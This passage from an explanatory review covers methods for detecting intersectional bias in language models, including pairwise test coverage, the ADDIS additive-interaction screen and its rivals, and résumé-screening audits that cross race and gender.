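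Duan and colleagues also used another model to judge whether the correct answer had stayed the same. In 8.3% of the apparent joint failures, neither change altered the correct answer alone, but the combination did. HINTER relies on the assumption that this never happens. The assumption is reasonable for most film reviews but riskier for human rights cases, where the model has to identify which articles of the European Convention were violated. Article 14 prohibits discrimination, so an applicant's race or sex can be relevant to the correct answer.

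### How much a pairwise suite leaves undiscovered

None of these experiments shows which failures a passing suite missed, because that requires running all the other combinations too. Wan and Wang (2026) did so in *M3-Test* for models that answer questions about images. The experiment varied image quality and spelling, so it did not test for bias, but it directly tested whether covering pairs is enough to find failures in a learned model.

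They used five kinds of image edit, such as blur and compression, and five kinds of text edit, such as typing errors and random capitals, each at four strengths. For each question, this gave 20 altered images, 20 altered questions and 400 combinations of the two. They ran all of these, plus the unaltered input, for 1,500 questions on four open-weight models, which produced about 2.6 million answers.

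Many questions passed every single-change test but failed when changes were combined. Qwen3-VL, the most accurate of the four models, answered 658 questions correctly in their original form and after all 40 single changes. It got 26% of these wrong under at least one of the 400 combinations, although it failed on only 0.4% of the combined inputs. An average over all inputs would therefore make the model look almost perfectly reliable.

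Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations per question. For pairwise testing, they treated the kind of image edit, its strength, the kind of text edit and its strength as four factors. Covering all pairs then takes at least 25 tests. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that each method found:

| Model | Random | Pairwise array | Strongest edits first | Order learned from other models |
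|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

The pairwise figures are averages over 64 different arrays and are better than random selection for every model, probably because a pairwise array includes every kind of image edit with every kind of text edit. A random set of 25 tests would miss about nine of the 25 pairings. Even with full pairwise coverage, the tests missed between 43% and 49% of the vulnerable questions. For Qwen3-VL, about 13% of the questions that passed an average array would still fail under some other combination.

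Results also depended on which array was used. For Qwen2.5-VL, the worst of the 64 arrays found 41% of the vulnerable questions and the best found 61%, though all had the same guarantee. Starting with the strongest edits worked better than any of the arrays.

The arrays missed so much because many failures depended on all four factors. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when the image was slightly blurred, and also when the question contained character errors like those scanning software makes. With both changes, it answered "brown". It had answered the same question correctly under each change alone and under all 25 combinations at maximum strength. A pairwise array includes only one of the 16 strength combinations for blur and scanning errors, so it could easily miss this failure.

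Pairwise testing would find every failure in the experiment if each altered image were one level of a single factor and each altered question were one level of another, because covering all pairs would then mean running all 400 combinations. A bias test involves the same choice about how to define the factors. Suppose a tester writes 16 prompts by combining four tones with four lengths, to be tested with five ethnic groups. If prompt wording is a single factor with 16 levels, covering every pair takes at least 80 tests. If tone and length are separate factors, 20 tests can cover all the pairs, but most of the 80 combinations of prompt and ethnic group are never tested. Both suites have "100% pairwise coverage", so the figure means little unless the tester also reports how they defined the factors.

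Most of the failures Wan and Wang found were repeatable. When they reran every combined failure of the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable inputs that had passed failed on the rerun. They also reviewed 71 failures by hand, choosing questions that had failed under only one combination, where a single grading mistake would matter most. They judged 80% of these failures to be genuine. Neither noise nor grading errors can therefore explain most of the failures that the pairwise arrays missed.

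The two methods that beat the arrays both relied on information about where failures were likely. The strongest-first order was based on the assumption that severe edits cause more failures, and the learned order ranked combinations by how often they had made the other three models fail on different images. Identity attributes have no equivalent of maximum blur, so a bias tester can't use the first method for them. The second could work if biases recur across models, but collecting the results from scratch took over 300,000 queries to the other models in this experiment, so the method makes sense only if a tester already has such results or expects to reuse them many times.

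## Tests on data with known interactions

If an audit of a real model flags Muslim women, nobody can look up whether the model treats them differently from what its treatment of women and of Muslims would predict. Rahul and colleagues therefore built datasets in which they knew exactly which cells interacted, and ran several published audit methods on them. Their results are the most direct evidence on how often audits mistake additive effects for interactions.

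### Comparing a group with each of its attributes

A common rule flags a group when it fares worse than each of its attributes does alone. Rahul and colleagues call this the *single-attribute criterion*. To apply it, they measure how far the model's answers about a group are from its average answers, then subtract the larger of the distances for the two attributes. A positive result, which they call the *excess*, counts as a sign of intersectional bias.

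In the earlier example, being a woman shifts anxiety by 3 points and being Muslim shifts depression by 4 points. Shifts in different outcomes are at right angles, so a Muslim woman is 5 points from the reference. The excess is 5 − 4 = 1, so the criterion flags her even though the two attributes do not interact.

This happens for most pairs of biases. Let **u** and **v** be the shifts for the two attributes, with **u** at least as long as **v**. If they simply add, the combined group's shift is **u** + **v**, and

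‖**u** + **v**‖² − ‖**u**‖² = ‖**v**‖² + 2 **u**·**v**.

The excess is positive whenever the right-hand side is positive. For shifts of equal length, **u**·**v** equals ‖**v**‖² times the cosine of the angle between them, so the excess is positive if the angle is less than 120°, where the cosine is above −½. Two unrelated biases measured on many outcomes tend to be roughly 90° apart, so the criterion will usually flag them. With only one outcome, such as a hiring score, two shifts can only point the same way or opposite ways, so without an interaction the criterion flags a group exactly when both attributes move the score in the same direction.

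It can also miss real interactions. Suppose being Muslim lowers anxiety by 4 points instead of raising depression. If the effects simply add, a Muslim woman is 1 point below the reference. An interaction of 1.5 points in either direction would put her 2.5 points below the reference or half a point above it, and both are closer to the reference than the 4 points below it for being Muslim alone.

Audits usually add a significance test, but it often doesn't isolate interactions. One common approach is to shuffle the identity labels among the test cases many times and check whether the real result stands out from the shuffled ones. Shuffling removes every effect of identity, including the main effects, so the cell for Muslim women can stand out because the model is biased against women and against Muslims separately, even without an interaction.

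In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) audited how models explain science and engineering problems to students. They gave GPT-4o-mini student profiles that added gender, income, caste and disability one at a time, and concluded that the attributes interact to produce larger gaps than their independent effects predict. Rahul and colleagues list this among the audits that compare a combination with each of its parts instead of with their sum. The gap would also widen as attributes accumulate if their effects simply added up.

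### Searching hundreds of cells

Even a correct test for interaction will produce false alarms if a tester applies it to enough cells. Rahul and colleagues tested 738 cells per model. If none of those cells contained an interaction and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the audit would still produce about 37 false alarms.

The *family-wise error rate* is the chance that a search reports at least one interaction that is not there. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, explains that at least one false alarm occurs exactly when the largest result in the search passes the threshold. To keep the rate at 5%, a tester can work out how large the largest result tends to get by chance and set a threshold that it passes only 5% of the time.

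In the CV example, women in group B scored 3 points below their additive prediction under the neutral wording. With 100 CVs in each of the four cells and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of that departure is 1 point. Chance alone would produce a departure of at least 3 standard errors about 0.3% of the time, so the result is strong evidence if the tester planned this one comparison. In a search of 738 such cells, about two would depart that far by chance.

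The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by 738, so an interaction must be about 4 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of about 2. The tester then needs roughly three times as many answers per cell to keep an 80% chance of finding the same interaction. A tester who suspects a specific combination can avoid needing the extra answers by naming that combination in advance.

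### How ADDIS works

Rahul and colleagues propose a method called ADDIS (Additive Intersectional Screen), which compares each cell with its additive prediction. They designed it for personas, short descriptions of invented people that a model rates on a questionnaire. It has five steps:

1. Fit a regression to all the answers, with a separate coefficient for every level of every attribute but no interaction terms. A persona's predicted answers are a constant plus the coefficients for its levels.
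2. Subtract each persona's predicted answers from its actual ones to get its residuals. Average the residuals over all the personas in a cell and calculate the length of the result. This length is the cell's distance from its additive prediction.
3. Build a dataset without interactions by keeping every prediction and randomly flipping the signs of each persona's residuals. Refit the regression and measure every cell's distance again. Repeat this 2,000 times.
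4. Standardise each cell's real distance by subtracting the average distance for that cell across the datasets and dividing by the standard deviation.
5. In each of the 2,000 datasets, record the largest standardised distance among all 738 cells. Flag a real cell only if its own exceeds 95% of these maxima.

The regression includes all the attributes because a cell might happen to contain more poor personas than usual. A regression on only the two attributes that define the cell would then make the effect of poverty look like an interaction.

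Flipping the signs works because an interaction shifts the residuals in its cell in the same direction. Random flips reverse about half of them, so the interaction cancels out, while the main effects remain in the predictions. The procedure adapts one that Freedman and Lane published in 1983. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) presents a general version for brain imaging, which also involves testing many locations at once.

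Standardising is necessary because small cells deviate more from their predictions by chance, and the largest cells here had over 20 times as many personas as the smallest. Without it, the smallest cells would determine the threshold for all the others.

### False alarms and missed interactions

For their benchmark, Rahul and colleagues made 150 datasets with realistic biases and noise but no interactions, so any interaction a method flags in them is a false positive. They started from the real answers of three small open models and rebuilt each persona's answers from the overall average, the average shift for each of the persona's attributes, and the persona's leftover variation with a random sign. To measure how many interactions each method finds, they also shifted the answers in chosen cells by known amounts.

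The table shows the results for answers summarised as nine scores, such as extraversion and anxiety. In the last two columns, the planted interactions were one standard deviation of the residuals in size. Precision is the share of flags that were correct.

| Method | Datasets with a false flag | False cells per dataset | Planted interactions found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute criterion, shuffled labels | 100% | 66.1 | 48% | 0.06 |
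| Single-attribute criterion, flipped residuals | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% | 0.99 |
| ADDIS | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% | 0.99 |

With shuffled labels, the criterion falsely flagged about 9% of all cells, and most of its flags were wrong even when there were real interactions. The second row shows the results after correcting the significance test by using flipped residuals, which keep the main effects. This removed nearly all the false alarms, but the criterion then found only a third of the interactions.

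It misses so many because it measures how far a group is from the average, which some interactions barely change. In the example, the Muslim woman starts 5 points away. An interaction of 1.5 points in the same direction moves her to 6.5. If the 1.5 points are on a third outcome, such as extraversion, she is only √(25 + 2.25) ≈ 5.2 points away. Rahul and colleagues planted interactions in both directions to measure the difference:

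| Size (standard deviations) | Direction | Repaired criterion | ADDIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Same as the combined shift | 43% | 38% |
| 0.4 | At a right angle to it | 0% | 53% |
| 0.8 | Same as the combined shift | 93% | 90% |
| 0.8 | At a right angle to it | 35% | 97% |

The right-angle case is probably more common when there are many outcomes. It is also the case where a combination has an effect that neither attribute has alone. But if a tester measures only one outcome, right angles are impossible, and ADDIS loses most of this advantage.

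The 84% needs qualification because the planted pattern copied cells that ADDIS had already flagged in real answers. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. In a separate test with five randomly chosen cells, ADDIS still found 95% of interactions of one standard deviation, 52% of those half that size and 2% of those one-fifth that size. Each dataset contained 10,000 personas, so even an audit that large can miss nearly all the small interactions.

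The 8.7% in the table is above the 5% target, but it comes from only 150 datasets. In a larger check with 500 datasets in each of 22 settings, the rate stayed between 2.6% and 7.0%.

### Rival tests and rating scales

Several older methods also test for departures from addition. The simplest is to fit a separate regression with an interaction term for each questionnaire item, then apply a Bonferroni correction. With ordinary standard errors, this method gave false alarms in 36% of the datasets summarised as scores and in all the datasets with individual items. With standard errors that allow noise to differ between cells, the rates fell to 9.3% and 3.3%, about the same as for ADDIS. This version found 76% of the planted interactions, compared with 84% for ADDIS, so it is nearly as good on continuous answers.

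Separate regressions are better than ADDIS at finding an interaction that affects only one item, because ADDIS combines all the items into one distance, which dilutes such an effect. ADDIS found 53% of these interactions and the separate regressions found 97%, although only about half of the regressions' flags were correct. A bias tester may well care about one particular answer, such as whether to invite an applicant, and should then test that answer on its own.

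Epidemiologists often use *multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* (MAIHDA). It adds a random effect for each subgroup to an additive model, which pulls estimates for small groups towards their additive predictions. According to *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, one advantage is that it predicts an interaction for every subgroup, whereas ordinary regression estimates only the interactions the researcher specifies. It also does not need a privileged group as the reference.

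*Understanding unequal ageing* notes that researchers disagree about how to interpret MAIHDA results on intersectional disadvantage. Researchers also judge the method's performance by different standards. In *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, Mahendran and colleagues (2022) compared several methods on simulated data and found MAIHDA the most accurate for estimating outcomes in intersectional groups, especially in small samples. Rahul and colleagues used it to search for interactions, and it gave false alarms in nearly every dataset. A method can estimate subgroup outcomes well on average and still be unsuitable for deciding which of 738 cells to report.

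That test of MAIHDA used answers rounded to a rating scale, which is the hardest case for every method. Rounding itself creates some interactions, because a score of 2.2, for example, rounds to 2 if either of two attributes adds 0.2 but to 3 if both do. The table shows the results for rounded answers, with planted interactions of two standard deviations:

| Method | Datasets with a false flag | Planted interactions found | Precision |
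|---|---|---|---|
| ADDIS | 20% | 78% | 0.72 |
| Single-attribute criterion, flipped residuals | 5% | 69% | 0.98 |
| Regression for each item | 99% | 59% | 0.20 |
| MAIHDA | 97% | 76% | 0.28 |
| PERMANOVA | 73% | 73% | 0.02 |

PERMANOVA's low precision is expected, because it tests a whole pair of attributes at once and cannot identify which cell is responsible. The repaired criterion looks good here, but it found only 5% of interactions one standard deviation in size, compared with 30% for ADDIS.

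The 20% for ADDIS excludes flags in cells where rounding alone creates an interaction large enough to detect. Counting those flags, as a literal reading of the study's pre-registration requires, raises the figure to 40%. Rahul and colleagues traced the extra flags to rounding by running a control that kept the rounded noise but made the expected answers exactly additive, which lowered the false alarm rate to 4.7%.

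Whether the extra flags are mistakes depends on what the tester wants to know. The interactions exist in the model's answers, but they are not evidence that it has learned anything specific to the combined group.

### Ten thousand Indian personas

Rahul and colleagues then used ADDIS to audit 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters, plus DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Their dataset, IndiPersona, contains 10,000 invented people with six attributes:

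| Attribute | Levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | 3 | transgender person |
| Age | 5 | senior citizen |
| Sexual orientation | 4 | queer |
| Socioeconomic status | 6 | poor working class |
| Religion | 6 | Jain |
| Caste or community | 31 | Dalit |

They assigned the attributes independently, except that a persona's religion had to be one in which its caste occurs. Like a conjoint experiment, this design can separate most effects without running every combination. The attributes form 971 pairs of levels, or 738 after excluding all pairs of caste and religion and any pair with fewer than 50 personas.

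Each persona appears in an everyday scene. One prompt describes a woman waiting for a ferry and mentions in passing that she is a young adult, lesbian, Hindu, lower middle class and from the Kamma community. The model then rates how much it agrees that "This person is the life of the party". With 82 such items per persona, the audit collected 820,000 answers from each model.

ADDIS flagged an average of 22 cells (3.0%) per open model on the nine summary scores and 55 (7.5%) on individual items. The single-attribute criterion with shuffled labels flagged 52 cells on the summary scores, but ADDIS flagged only about nine of those cells. If a tester counted every positive excess, significant or not, the criterion would flag 75% to 83% of cells, about the same share as in data without interactions.

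Gender identity and sexual orientation had the largest interaction of any pair of attributes in every model on the summary scores. Their 12 cells made up less than 2% of those tested but accounted for a third of the flags. The cells for queer transgender people and heterosexual transgender people showed interactions in all 13 open models, and the cell for queer men did in 12. These three results are not independent, because a strong interaction in one cell also shifts the averages for other cells that share an attribute with it. When Rahul and colleagues added the queer transgender cell to the regression, the interaction for queer men remained significant in only four of the 12 models.

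The interactions were small in practical terms. For a queer transgender persona, a typical model's score on a 0-to-21 anxiety questionnaire was 0.28 points lower than expected from the separate effects of the two labels. The direction of this effect also depended on the prompt's wording. It was negative in seven of 12 models with the original wording, but in only five with one rewording and one with another. The combinations that showed interactions changed less with the wording. At least two of four key combinations of gender identity and orientation showed interactions in ten models with one rewording and in eight with the other.

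Individual flags were less dependable. When Rahul and colleagues repeated the audit of five models with 5,000 new personas, only about half of the flagged cells were significant again. Some real interactions will have missed significance because the new sample was half the size, but a single flagged cell is still only a reason to investigate further.

In all 13 models, the largest effect of a scene on individual items was bigger than the largest effect of an identity label. Leaving the scene out of the regression raised the false-alarm rate to as much as 23.5% in one model. Adding it brought the rate back close to 5% and kept nearly all the real flags. A tester who varies context as well as identity should therefore include every context factor in the additive prediction.

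Some flagged cells may reflect confusion instead of bias. Assigning gender and sexual orientation independently produced contradictory personas, such as men described as lesbian, and that cell was significant in 11 models on individual items. The ratings measure traits that a model attributes to a person, and a lower anxiety rating does not necessarily harm that person. It might help in a job interview but could delay treatment in a clinic.

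*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found few interactions when it tested two-by-two combinations of race, gender and age. It describes the interaction as "real but sparse and model-specific". Nearly all the significant interactions came from two models, with five in Llama and six in Qwen3-14B. All six in Qwen involved race and adolescents, while those in Llama involved gender with either race or older age.

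### Caste and class in controlled quartets

ADDIS found no caste interaction in more than four of the 13 open models, but it had little data to detect one. With 31 castes and six classes, the average cell contains only about 54 personas, compared with 833 for gender identity and sexual orientation.

Rahul and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test using *quartets*, sets of four personas that are identical except for two labels. One persona has both original labels, two have one label changed, and the fourth has both changed. Comparing the four measures the interaction directly, and differences between scenes or other attributes cancel out. As a reference, they also changed age and class by one small step each, where they expected little interaction:

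| Labels changed | Median size of interaction | Models where it exceeds the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle to upper middle class (reference) | 0.47 | |

The first row confirms the main finding of the larger audit. In the second row, models tended to rate poor working-class Dalits as more conscientious and less extraverted than their two labels predict. The larger audit almost entirely missed this interaction, since ADDIS flagged these personas in only two models on individual items and in none on the summary scores. ADDIS's failure to flag a cell is therefore weak evidence that the cell has no interaction, especially when an attribute has many levels.

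The quartets also made it possible to check HINTER's rule for hidden biases. Applied to each item, the rule flagged all four rows of the table in every model, including the reference. It also flagged nearly every item in simulated data where effects only add. Its agreement with the measured interactions was 0.059, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. HINTER can still be useful for finding inputs that fail, but its counts do not estimate how often identities interact.

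All these tests cover only pairs. When Rahul and colleagues planted a pure three-way interaction, ADDIS could detect it through the three pairs it contains, but only if it was large (one standard deviation on the summary scores, two on individual items). A flagged pair may therefore depend on a third attribute, and smaller three-way interactions will go unnoticed.

### Fairness metrics and simulated survey respondents

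Kanubala and Valera also used data with known biases, and found that fairness metrics respond more strongly to additive biases than to an interaction alone. They simulated five sets of 10,000 loan decisions, with different kinds of bias or none. Their finding is less informative than it looks, because the simulated interaction applies only to Black women and so also changes the averages for women and for Black applicants. By the paper's own definitions, that dataset is not purely intersectional because it has main effects too. The result also depends on how strong they made each bias. The near-zero scores for unbiased data mean little, because Kanubala and Valera rescaled each metric so that its lowest score across the five datasets became zero.

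Their more convincing result comes from varying the strength of one kind of bias at a time. Every metric rose steadily when they strengthened either the additive biases or the interaction. A high score on an "intersectional" fairness metric therefore shows that some group fares badly, but not whether its attributes interact.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, studied models that stand in for survey respondents. They asked eight models to predict how Americans with one, two or three given identities would answer questions from 15 Pew surveys, and compared the predictions with the real answers. Among real respondents, the effects of identities on opinion were close to additive. In a typical pair, each identity contributed about 95% of its separate effect.

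The models behaved differently. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured a model's error for each identity, meaning the difference between its predicted answers and the real ones. If a model is told that someone is Black and Republican and uses both facts, its error for the pair should resemble the sum of its errors for each identity. If it ignores one fact, its error for the pair should resemble its error for the other identity alone. A single identity's error was the better match in 75% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

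That figure also needs checking against cases with known answers, because the better of two single identities will sometimes give the best match by luck. Rennard and Xypolopoulos created such cases artificially from GPT-4o-mini's own errors and noise. A single identity gave the best match 40.3% of the time when the errors were additive and 84.3% of the time when the model ignored one identity. GPT-4o-mini's actual result of 78.4% is 87% of the way from the first figure to the second. With three identities, the full sum gave the best match in at most 10% of cases.

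They also found that a small sample can create a false finding about rare groups. Prediction errors at first looked largest for unusual combinations such as Republican atheists, but the surveys included few such people, so the survey results for them were also noisy. For Republican atheists, sampling noise accounted for 0.099 of an average error of 0.277, and the remaining 0.178 was lower than for typical groups.

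Both this study and the IndiPersona audit show why an additive prediction is needed, but their results differ on how often models depart from it. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that models usually do not combine two identities additively, while ADDIS flagged only 3.0% of cells. Part of the difference comes from the tests. With 738 cells to search, ADDIS flags one only when the evidence is strong, so many unflagged cells may contain smaller interactions. The tasks also differ, since one involves predicting a group's opinions from one or two labels and the other involves rating a person described by six. Running both analyses on the same prompts would show how much each difference matters.

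## Audits that combine identity attributes

Many audits that cross identity attributes test résumé screening, where a tester can keep a candidate's experience fixed and change only the name. An, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran one of the largest such audits in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-3.5 to give a score from 0 to 100 to each of about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs. Each résumé combined work history, education and skills drawn at random from real résumés. It also carried a name typical of a Black woman, a white woman, a Black man or a white man, with about 90,000 résumés in each group.

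The table shows each group's average score compared with that of white men, after adjustment for other features of the résumé:

| | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 | +0.223 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 | +0.682 |
| Black minus white | −0.303 | +0.156 | |

The main analysis compares groups and does not test for an interaction, but these figures are enough to calculate one. If the separate effects simply added together, Black women would score 0.223 − 0.303 = −0.080. They scored +0.379, so the interaction, measured from the reference cell, is +0.459 points. That is about as large as the average gender gap (0.452).

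The interaction is unlikely to be due to chance. The average race gap of −0.074 was significant only at the 10% level, which implies a standard error of about 0.04. An interaction's standard error is twice that of a main effect, so here it would be about 0.08, which puts the interaction more than five standard errors from zero.

A Black name lowered men's scores and raised women's, so the two effects nearly cancelled on average, and an audit of race alone would have found almost no gap. Because the effect changes direction between men and women, rescaling the scores could not remove the interaction.

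The interaction also affects decisions. If an employer invited everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates would pass. Compared with white men, white women would be 1.4 percentage points more likely to pass, Black men 1.4 points less likely and Black women 1.7 points more likely. The gaps for white women and Black men add up to zero, so an additive model predicts no gap for Black women, and the interaction is 1.7 points.

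*PNAS Nexus* published a later version of the study in 2025. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), that version covered five models from four developers. All five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

### Thirteen model versions and six groups

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) found a much less regular pattern across 13 model versions on eight public platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each model rated three résumés from 1 to 100: a strong one for a finance job, a good one for a human resources (HR) job and a weak one for a senior fraud prevention job. The names signalled six combinations of race or ethnicity (Black, Hispanic or white) and gender (male or female), and a version without a name served as a control. The stated design gives each group nine ratings per model and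 résumé, but the paper's interaction tests imply 18.

Webster's main analysis compares each group with the nameless control. Gemini's fast version, for example, rated the weak résumé 8 to 24 points lower when it had a name, whichever of the six groups the name suggested. Much of that drop comes from the presence of a name, and comparing the groups with each other removes the part they all share.

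An exploratory analysis did test for interactions between race and gender, and several were significant at the 5% level. Two of them involved the same HR résumé and the same developer's models:

| Men's score minus women's | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fast version | +0.7 | +1.5 | −9.5 |
| Gemini, slow version | −8.4 | +0.1 | −3.4 |

The fast version mainly penalised white men; the slow version, Black men. The evidence for a real difference between the versions is weak, because testing 13 models on three résumés each would produce about two significant interactions by chance, and the p-values here were not very small (0.023 and 0.029).

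Grok's fast version gave all six groups the same score as the control on two of the three résumés, but this may not mean that it evaluates candidates fairly. When Webster sent it résumés for the wrong job, it rated the fraud candidate 92 for the HR position, the same as the HR candidate, and the finance candidate 89. A model may show no bias simply because its scores barely depend on the résumé.

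### Callbacks and salaries

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to decide, yes or no, whether to call back candidates for about 6,000 real job postings. For each model, they compared 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed in race and, for all but one model, 48,048 pairs who differed in gender. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. In every later model, the racial gap was either not significant or favoured Black names (by up to 3.0 points), and the gender gap was either not significant or favoured women (by up to 5.8 points).

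These averages understate how often the name changed the decision. GPT-3.5 gave the two candidates different decisions in 5.8% of the race pairs. The white candidate got the callback in 953 of these pairs and the Black candidate in 443, so many of the differences cancelled out in the averages.

The design crosses race with gender and compares men with women within each race. The data could therefore show whether the gender gap depends on race, but Gao and colleagues report only the average gap.

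For their audit in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one male and one female for each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and white. Five models estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior HR expert. The full design required 1,490,400 requests.

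When told to use the entire profile, every model estimated a higher average salary for the male versions in both roles and in all six groups. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715, or about 1% to 3%, depending on the model and role. Race differences were less consistent. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5, but none were for Llama.

The main results include the gender gap within each group but no test of whether the gap differs between groups. A gap in the same direction in every group rules out a reversal in the averages but not an interaction, because the gap could still be several times larger in one group than in another.

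### Why the audits disagree

The model itself is one obvious cause. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. These models turn texts into numbers and can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. They preferred white-associated names to Black-associated ones in 85% of tests and favoured women's names in only 11%. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods reversed the older bias in chat models.

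But that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 favoured women in one audit and men in two others:

| Audit | What GPT-3.5 produced | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | 0.45 points higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes-or-no callback | 1.9 percentage points lower |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary, as a recruiter | $1,130 lower |

The audits asked GPT-3.5 different questions and may also have used different releases of it. A salary estimate may partly be a prediction of what someone already earns, so a model could favour women for interviews while predicting lower pay for them. That would not explain why the scores and the callbacks disagree, since both are judgments of whether a candidate should advance.

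When a model chooses between two candidates, the order in which they are listed can also affect its choice. *Fragile preferences* reports that, when one candidate was male and the other female, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time but chose whichever candidate was in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. A tester who always listed the man first would mostly measure the effect of order.

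Differences in wording explain part of the disagreement too. Keita and colleagues' female versions had different descriptions as well as different names, such as "empathetic" where the male version had "decisive". In the language of factorial designs, name and wording are aliased. To separate them, the team ran a further experiment on 300 résumés that included the two missing combinations, a male name with female-coded wording and the reverse. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate in the recruiter role:

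| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the male advantage comes from the wording, so it does not contradict audits in which the same model slightly favours women's names. For the other three models, a male name still raised the salary when the wording was the same. The team could not include GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had retired it, so the conflict in the earlier table remains unexplained.

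The job and the quality of the résumé may also matter. In Webster's audit, Gemini's slow version rated Black men below the control by 0.4 points for the finance job, 6.4 for the HR job and 10.8 for the fraud job. But the finance résumé was the strongest and the fraud résumé the weakest, so the audit can't show whether the job or the candidate's qualifications caused the variation.

### Names as signals

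Résumé audits usually signal identity through names, which is a particular problem for measuring interactions because each cell needs its own names, and anything peculiar about the names in one cell can look like an interaction. Suppose names shift a model's scores with a standard deviation of 1 point for reasons unrelated to race or gender. With three first names per cell, as in Webster's audit, the names alone would give the difference between two gender gaps a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Repeating the same queries would not reduce this variation.

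Using more names reduces the effect of any one name's chance associations. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names in each cell, enough to make this effect negligible. But more names do not help if they all carry the same unwanted signal. Webster notes that names also suggest class, region and immigration history, and that people perceive a name as less strongly racial if it is common among highly educated mothers. A penalty for distinctively Black men's names could therefore be partly a penalty for perceived class.

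A model may also fail to pick up the intended signal. Webster asked every model to guess the gender and ethnicity behind each name, and all of them answered as intended. Keita and colleagues added pronouns, affiliations and, for some groups, a language to the names. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white versions only 8%. When the models failed, they usually answered that they could not tell. White and Native American candidates also tended to get the lowest salary estimates. The differences in salary may reflect how clearly a profile signals a minority group rather than which group it signals.

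### Adding attributes to existing test items

Another way to build an audit is to add more attributes to questions from a single-attribute benchmark. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method to create ComFair, which has 479,066 modified items. For example, "the female employee" becomes "the older female employee" while the rest of the sentence stays the same. GPT-5.2 inserted the words and rejected implausible results such as "child female employee". Experts then checked a tenth of the remaining items and approved 93.5% of that sample.

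The items cover four tasks. About three-quarters ask a model either to recognise whether a statement is biased or to select an answer, and the rest ask it to continue a text or reply in a conversation. For the tasks with correct answers, Zhang and colleagues calculate two rates:

- *Aggravation* is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong after the addition.
- *Masking* is the share of originally wrong answers that become correct. They call it masking because the improvement can hide a failure on the original item.

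The table gives examples from the recognition task, where the original items were about gender. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Model | Word added | F1 before | F1 after | Aggravation | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Black | 0.471 | 0.641 | 34% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | White | 0.471 | 0.353 | 44% | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | Black | 0.653 | 0.801 | 17% | 52% |
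| Qwen3-8B | Black | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0% | 0% |

Adding "Black" improved Claude's overall score but made a third of its correct answers wrong, which an average alone would hide. Qwen3-8B looks perfectly stable, but it would also get these results by calling every statement biased if about 80% of them were. DeepSeek-V3.2 had exactly the same F1 of 0.891 after either word, which makes this explanation more plausible.

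The two rates have different denominators, so they are hard to compare when a model makes few errors. On the selection task, DeepSeek's reasoning model had 2.5% aggravation and 56% masking after Zhang and colleagues added "White". Six new errors among 241 correct answers and five corrections among nine wrong ones would produce those figures. The masking rate is more than 20 times the aggravation rate, but the model got slightly worse overall.

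For the writing tasks, another model scores each text for bias from 0 to 100, and the two measures become the average size of the increases and of the decreases in that score. Adding "White" to items about gender raised the average bias score of the continuations for all ten models, by 1 to 11 points. The effect of adding "Black" depended on the judge. For six of the models, Zhang and colleagues also report results from a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Adding "Black" raised the scores from the first judge, GPT-5.2, for four of these six models but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores for all six.

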